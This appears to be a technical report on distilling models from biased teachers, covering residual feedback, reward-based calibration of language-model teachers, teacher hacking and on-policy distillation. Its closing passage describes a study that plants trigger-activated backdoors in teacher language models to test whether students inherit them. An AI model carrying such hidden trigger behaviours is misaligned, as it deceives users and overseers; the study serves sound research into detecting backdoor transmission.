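The loop treats the labels as correct on average. If they contain a systematic error d(x), so that y = f₀(x) + d(x) + w, the loop learns f₀ + d. An oversmooth teacher may have been filtering out part of this error. Suppose d is a pattern of size 0.5 in component B of the running example. A copying student with no penalty learns 9.1% of it, or about 0.05. A feedback student with γ = 0.001 learns 90%, or 0.45. Removing the teacher's bias can therefore make the student worse if fine detail in the labels is mostly error.

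Bach shows that biased observations cause the same confusion in forecasting. The average adjustment combines the model's bias with that of the observations, and the two cannot be separated using the average alone. If a temperature model is perfect but the thermometers read 0.5 degrees too high, the forecasts appear too low, and repeating the correction raises them until they are also 0.5 degrees too high.

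Random label errors are easier to handle than structured ones because they tend to average out. *ITBoost* (2026) tries to identify mislabelled examples by how irregularly their residuals change between boosting rounds, but acknowledges that this does not work for every kind of error. Without clean validation data or other outside supervision, no purely data-driven method can reliably distinguish structured label errors from examples that are merely hard. For example, if annotators consistently mistake one rare bird species for another, the errors follow a pattern that the feedback loop can learn.

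Held-out labels from the same process as the training labels contain the same systematic error, so a student that has learned this error will appear accurate. Detecting the error requires measuring a random sample again with an independent, more reliable method and averaging the differences within each important group. If both measurements have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, their differences have a standard deviation of 0.42. About 200 examples in a group then give the average difference a standard error of 0.03, which is enough to detect a systematic error of 0.1. Having the same annotators repeat the work under the same instructions would reveal their random slips, but not a mistake caused by the instructions.

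## Testing the method on neural networks and language models

The exact results on feedback depend on fixed shrinkage factors, which neural networks do not have. The evidence for neural networks comes from a simulation and a study of photographs, both by Yamamoto and Wainwright. For language models, the closest counterpart of residual feedback has been studied only in theory, and most experiments test copying and its variants.

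### Small networks

In the simulation, the student is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The number of units replaces the penalty γ as a tuning parameter. The teacher is a network of the same kind with only two hidden units, so it can fit a line with at most two bends. As the number of source labels grows, copying's error on held-out target data levels off, while feedback's error keeps falling to a substantially lower value.

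Yamamoto and Wainwright describe this teacher inconsistently. In the text it has two ReLU units, but in the caption under the results it is a regression stump (a single-split tree). Both are far too small to fit the curve in one round. But with one input variable, either can fit part of any pattern left in the residuals, because any such pattern correlates with some bent line and with some step. Feedback should therefore beat copying with either teacher, though the size of the gap could differ.

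They also plot fitted curves for their biased teachers (the boosted trees, the kernel method and the ten-unit network) under four pairs of source and target distributions. The copying students reproduce each teacher's characteristic errors, while the feedback students move towards the true curve round by round.

### Corrupted photographs

The study of photographs uses ImageNette, a set of 13,394 images in ten classes that are easy to tell apart. Yamamoto and Wainwright took ResNet18, an image network trained on the much larger ImageNet, and trained its last two layers for four more epochs (passes through the data). The network then classified about 98% of the images correctly. Its last layer represents each image as 512 numbers, or features. Yamamoto and Wainwright reduced these to the 40 combinations that vary most, and gave only those to the teacher and the student.

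The student is a logistic model, which computes a weighted sum of the 40 features for each class. The teachers are networks with two hidden layers. The first layer has 4 units in the strongly biased teacher and 16 in the moderately biased one, and the second has 32 in both. The strongly biased teacher therefore has to separate the ten classes using 4 values computed from the 40 features.

The source images are clean, and the target images are corrupted at five levels of severity. The two corruptions are "pixelate", which makes the image blocky, and "elastic blur", which distorts it. Each comparison uses 100 random splits of the data, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for validation. The measure is cross-entropy on the corrupted validation images, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

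Copying had a slightly lower loss than feedback at low corruption, but feedback overtook it as the corruption increased. With pixelated images, feedback did better than copying with both teachers. With elastic blur, its advantage was much larger with the strongly biased teacher. This agrees with the regression theory.

Both methods used the same kind of teacher, the same student and the same images, so the difference must come from how each method passes the teacher's labels to the student. A lucky split is unlikely to explain it, because the experiment was repeated 100 times. However, the splits all come from one pool of images, so the confidence intervals do not measure how much the result would vary on another dataset.

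The most important missing comparison is again with a student fitted directly to the source labels. The logistic student has only 410 parameters, and each split provides about 9,400 labelled training images, so direct fitting should work well. If direct fitting performed as well as feedback at high corruption, the teacher would be unnecessary.

The study also has little bearing on deep students, because the student here is a simple formula applied to features from a network that had probably seen many of these photographs in training. The shift may also not be pure covariate shift. Corruption does not change what an image shows, but a blurred horn could have the same 40 features as a sharp petrol pump, which would change the relation between features and labels. Finally, a lower cross-entropy does not necessarily mean more correct answers, because a student can also lower it by being less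 confident in its wrong answers.

### Correcting a language-model teacher with rewards

Residual feedback doesn't work for generated text, because a correct essay can't be subtracted from a generated one. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses rewards instead. A verifier scores complete answers to the source prompts between 0 and 1, but the method has no scores for the target prompts. The student's objective is its average reward on the target prompts minus ρ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a pretrained reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The oracle student is now the one that maximizes this objective.

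With no limit on the student, the best policy's probability for each answer is the pretrained model's probability times exp(reward/ρ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if the pretrained model assigns equal probability to a right and a wrong answer and ρ = 1, the best policy gives the right one a probability of 73%.

Language models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method keeps the original teacher frozen and adjusts a separate copy, the calibrated teacher. One round works as follows:

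1. Pick a source prompt and a position in the answer at random. The frozen teacher writes an answer, and its token at that position becomes one candidate. The student proposes another token for the same position.
2. Choose between the two candidates in proportion to their probabilities under the pretrained model. Let the pretrained model finish the answer, and ask the verifier for its reward R.
3. Accept the result with probability exp((R − 1)/ρ). If it is accepted, adjust the calibrated teacher to make the chosen token more likely relative to the other one. If not, leave the calibrated teacher unchanged.
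4. Let the student answer some target prompts, and take one gradient step that brings it closer to the calibrated teacher on those answers.
5. Draw a second candidate student at random from all permitted parameter values. Estimate how far each candidate is from the calibrated teacher, using fresh answers, and keep the closer one.

Step 3 removes the bias. The chance that a token is both chosen and accepted is proportional to its pretrained probability times the average of exp(R/ρ) over its possible completions. This product is the token's relative weight under the best policy, so accepted comparisons reflect the best policy's preference between the two tokens. The frozen teacher can propose poor tokens, but it does not affect which one wins.

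Rejection can waste many of the rewards. At ρ = 1, the method keeps 37% of the answers with zero reward. At ρ = 0.1, it keeps only about one in 22,000 of them, so prompts that the pretrained model rarely answers correctly contribute almost nothing.

Unlike residual feedback, this method never fits the teacher to the student's errors. The correction accumulates in the calibrated teacher, and the student contributes to it mainly by proposing alternative tokens. One could therefore finish calibrating the teacher before training the student. Hu and colleagues prove that alternating between the two gives a smaller error in the long run for the same number of rewards and sampled answers, but only under further conditions on how the student's proposals improve the comparisons.

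### What the guarantee requires

The main assumption is realizability, which means that a single setting of the calibrated teacher's parameters reproduces the best policy at every point in every answer, for both source and target prompts. Corrections learned on the source then carry over to the target. The source comparisons must also vary enough to determine every parameter.

In this report's terms, realizability means that the teacher class is not misspecified, so it contains the right answer even if the teacher's parameters are wrong. The student class may still be too small. The theory therefore doesn't cover, for example, a teacher network with too few units to represent the right answer.

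After T rounds, the student's expected shortfall from the oracle student is at most a constant times (T + 1)^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. Over T rounds, the method uses T rewards and samples 3T(T + 3)/2 answers to target prompts. That is about 1.5 million answers for 1,000 rounds and 384 million for 16,000. The student's KL divergence from the oracle student may shrink even more slowly, at a rate that depends on the model.

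If the calibration is exact on the source but only approximate on the target, the bound on the shortfall gains a transfer term,

2ρHδ,

where H is the maximum answer length in tokens and δ is the largest error in any token's log-probability on the target. For one-token answers with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.01. For answers of 500 tokens it is 5, which is useless when rewards only range from 0 to 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would require δ = 0.001. The term assumes that the worst error occurs at every token, so actual losses could be much smaller.

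### Eight prompts where copying fails

Hu and colleagues also construct a case in which copying never reaches the oracle student. It has eight target prompts in two groups of four, and each answer is a single "yes" or "no". The pretrained model gives each answer a probability of one half, and ρ = 1. The table lists logits, the logarithms of the odds of "yes".

| Prompt | Group 1: best policy | Group 1: teacher | Group 2: best policy | Group 2: teacher |
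|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 |

The teacher is right about six prompts and leans slightly towards "yes" on the other two, whose correct answers differ. The student has only one logit per group. Its best choice is the average of the best policy's logits, which gives (1/2, 0). Copying averages the teacher's logits instead and gives (5/16, 9/32). A penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model changes this to

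(5/16, 9/32)/(1 + β).

No value of β leads to (1/2, 0), because the penalty shrinks both logits by the same factor, whereas the first must rise and the second must fall to zero. The teacher gives no weight to the feature that separates the two uncertain target prompts, but the source prompts vary in that feature, so source rewards solve the problem.

The gap is real but small. The next table adds a student of the same class fitted directly to the source rewards, a comparison that Hu and colleagues do not make. The last column is the shortfall on the measure that includes the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

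| Student | Logits | Expected correct answers | Shortfall from oracle student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle student | (0.50, 0) | 53.1% | 0 |
| Copying, β = 0 | (0.31, 0.28) | 51.9% | 0.007 |
| Copying, β = 1 | (0.16, 0.14) | 51.0% | 0.008 |
| Fitted directly to source rewards | (1.27, 0.53) | 57.0% | 0.046 |

The teacher is right 67.7% of the time. Direct fitting has the largest shortfall because "yes" is the correct answer to every source prompt, so the student becomes too likely to answer "yes". That student still gives the most correct answers of any in the table, so which method looks best depends on how much one values staying close to the pretrained model.

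The calibrated teacher leads the student to (1/2, 0) in the limit, but the constants in the theory are extreme. For this example, the prescribed calibration step stays above 1 for about 38 million rounds, although the parameter vector is limited to a length of 3. Anyone applying the method would therefore have to choose the step by trial and error. In a realistic network, the randomly drawn student in step 5 would also almost never win. Hu and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

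### Copying a language model for too long

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of an imperfect teacher by treating a third model, the "oracle", as the truth. The oracle is an instruction-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the teacher and student on a limited number of the oracle's answers, then trained the student further on the teacher's outputs. The teachers and students are older T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the tasks are summarisation, English-to-German translation and following instructions.

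The oracle wrote answers to 25,000 summarisation prompts, 50,000 translation prompts and 100,000 instruction prompts. The second stage used 200,000, 450,000 and 500,000 prompts for the same three tasks, respectively, and relied only on the teacher's judgement. Tiapkin and colleagues tracked the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out prompts. They call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student would stop approaching the teacher on held-out prompts.

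When a student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The rise did not occur when the teacher or the student generated new answers for every batch, and the distance stayed stable when training lasted only one to three epochs.

They then varied the fixed dataset. Keeping the total number of answers the same but using half the prompts with two answers each, or a fifth of the prompts with five answers each, made the hacking worse. Keeping all the prompts and collecting two or three answers to each brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. When the number of teacher answers is limited, it is therefore better to collect them for different prompts.

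This is consistent with the regression result that extra unlabelled inputs don't reduce the teacher's bias, because that bias is the same whether the teacher's answers are old or new. New answers prevented the deterioration, so the likely cause was that the student fit one particular sample of answers, in addition to any bias all the answers shared. None of these remedies adds information about the oracle that the teacher lacks.

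The distance from the teacher also provides a warning sign of hacking that does not require knowing the truth. On logarithmic scales, this distance fell along a straight line with new answers, but departed from that line with fixed answers as hacking set in. However, a straight line is not evidence that the teacher is right.

Copying is less risky when the teacher is well matched to the data. Xie and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on web text, either directly or by matching the probabilities of a medium-sized GPT-2 trained on the same text. The distilled student reached a given validation loss in fewer steps than the one trained directly, especially on less predictable text, as their theory predicts. They also cite large-scale distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which a student with enough data and an optimally chosen teacher did no better than the same model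 trained on the real text.

### Teaching on the student's own answers

A student trained on a teacher's answers does not practise recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the motivation to earlier work on imitation. If a learner has an error rate of ε on the expert's path, its total error over T steps grows like εT² in the worst case. Asking the expert for guidance along the learner's path slows this growth, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

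In both on-policy distillation and residual feedback, the teacher responds to what the student currently does. But on-policy distillation uses the gap between student and teacher as its signal, whereas residual feedback estimates the gap between student and labels. An unrestricted on-policy student therefore stops changing once it matches the teacher, as a copying student does.

The teacher may also be less reliable on the student's answers than on its own. Song and Zheng describe a study of mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher continued the student's partial answers less accurately as they grew longer. In a study with images, giving the teacher more of the student's faulty reasoning shifted its preference from the correct answer towards the student's wrong one. Testing the teacher only on its own answers would miss both problems.

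A teacher with a higher reward than the student can still make the student worse. Song and Zheng report a mathematical counterexample in which an idealised step towards such a teacher lowers the student's reward. The same happens in the eight-prompt example, where a student that starts as the oracle student and then copies the teacher without a penalty falls from 53.1% to 51.9% correct, although the teacher scores 67.7%.

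A student can go beyond its teacher without rewards by exaggerating what the teacher has learned. The method compares the teacher with a reference model and moves the student further in the direction of the difference. In mathematics and coding tests, some exaggeration helped, but too much reduced performance and lengthened the answers. Like rescaling a smoother's predictions, exaggeration probably does little to restore a component that the teacher has nearly removed.

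Other methods bring in outside information. Song and Zheng describe several, and the table shows what each adds.

| Outside information | What the teacher contributes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A check of whether the answer is correct decides which of the teacher's corrections to keep | Corrections for individual tokens | Reversing the rule made results worse, even though it removed a similar share of corrections |
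| A reward sets the direction of the update | The size of the update at each token | Gains lasted where those of plain on-policy distillation and simple mixtures did not |
| A demonstration, shown only to a copy of the student that acts as teacher | Probabilities informed by the demonstration | Better than ordinary training on demonstrations in a science task, but not for the smallest model |
| Rewards, combined with a teacher that keeps adapting | The gap between its probabilities and the student's | The student answered more questions correctly while the teacher's own score fell |

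The last result also supports choosing a teacher by testing its students. Another method combines a verifier's reward with guidance from the teacher. Students trained this way exceeded their teachers' reported scores when student and teacher were the same size or when there were several teachers. A student smaller than its teacher still scored lower than the teacher.

Gains from these methods do not always come from the intended source. In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student that was given a list of grading criteria. The student also improved on the original model when the criteria were generic or taken at random from other questions. A control with uninformative guidance is therefore as useful here as in ordinary distillation.

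The results also depend on when the student is tested. When distillation prepared students for later training with rewards, it raised accuracy only slightly before that training but gave a larger advantage after it. Of two ways of measuring the mismatch with the teacher, the one that did better before reward training did worse on 14 of 20 tasks afterwards.

### Traces of the teacher in the student

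Students also pick up habits that have little to do with accuracy. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student's teacher can be identified from the student's outputs, given a known set of candidates. The tasks were summarisation, question answering and instruction following. Overlap in short word sequences was an unreliable clue, but the students' preferred patterns of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, resembled those of their teachers.

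This is evidence that the student inherited the teacher's style, but not necessarily its ability. Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which students closely imitated how a teacher answered but lacked its underlying competence. A student that sounds like its teacher may therefore make different mistakes, which judging it by style could miss.

Researchers can study how a bias passes from teacher to student by planting a known behaviour in the teacher and looking for it in the student. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) does this with backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It covers three pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with teachers of 3 or 4 billion parameters and students of 0.5 or 1 billion. Some students learn only from the teacher's written answers, while others also match its probabilities for each next token. Both groups train on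 the same text, so comparing them can show whether the probabilities transmit something that the text does not.

For the Qwen and Llama teachers, two further students differ only in the order of training and in which 150 prompts contain the trigger, which indicates how much the result varies by chance. Each model then answers eight versions of 120 held-out instructions, eight times per version, giving 7,680 answers per model.

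That is 960 answers per version. If the answers were independent, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But repeated answers to the same instruction tend to be alike, and if they were identical, the standard error would be 4.6 points. Adding new instructions is therefore a better way to detect a weak bias than sampling more answers to the old ones.
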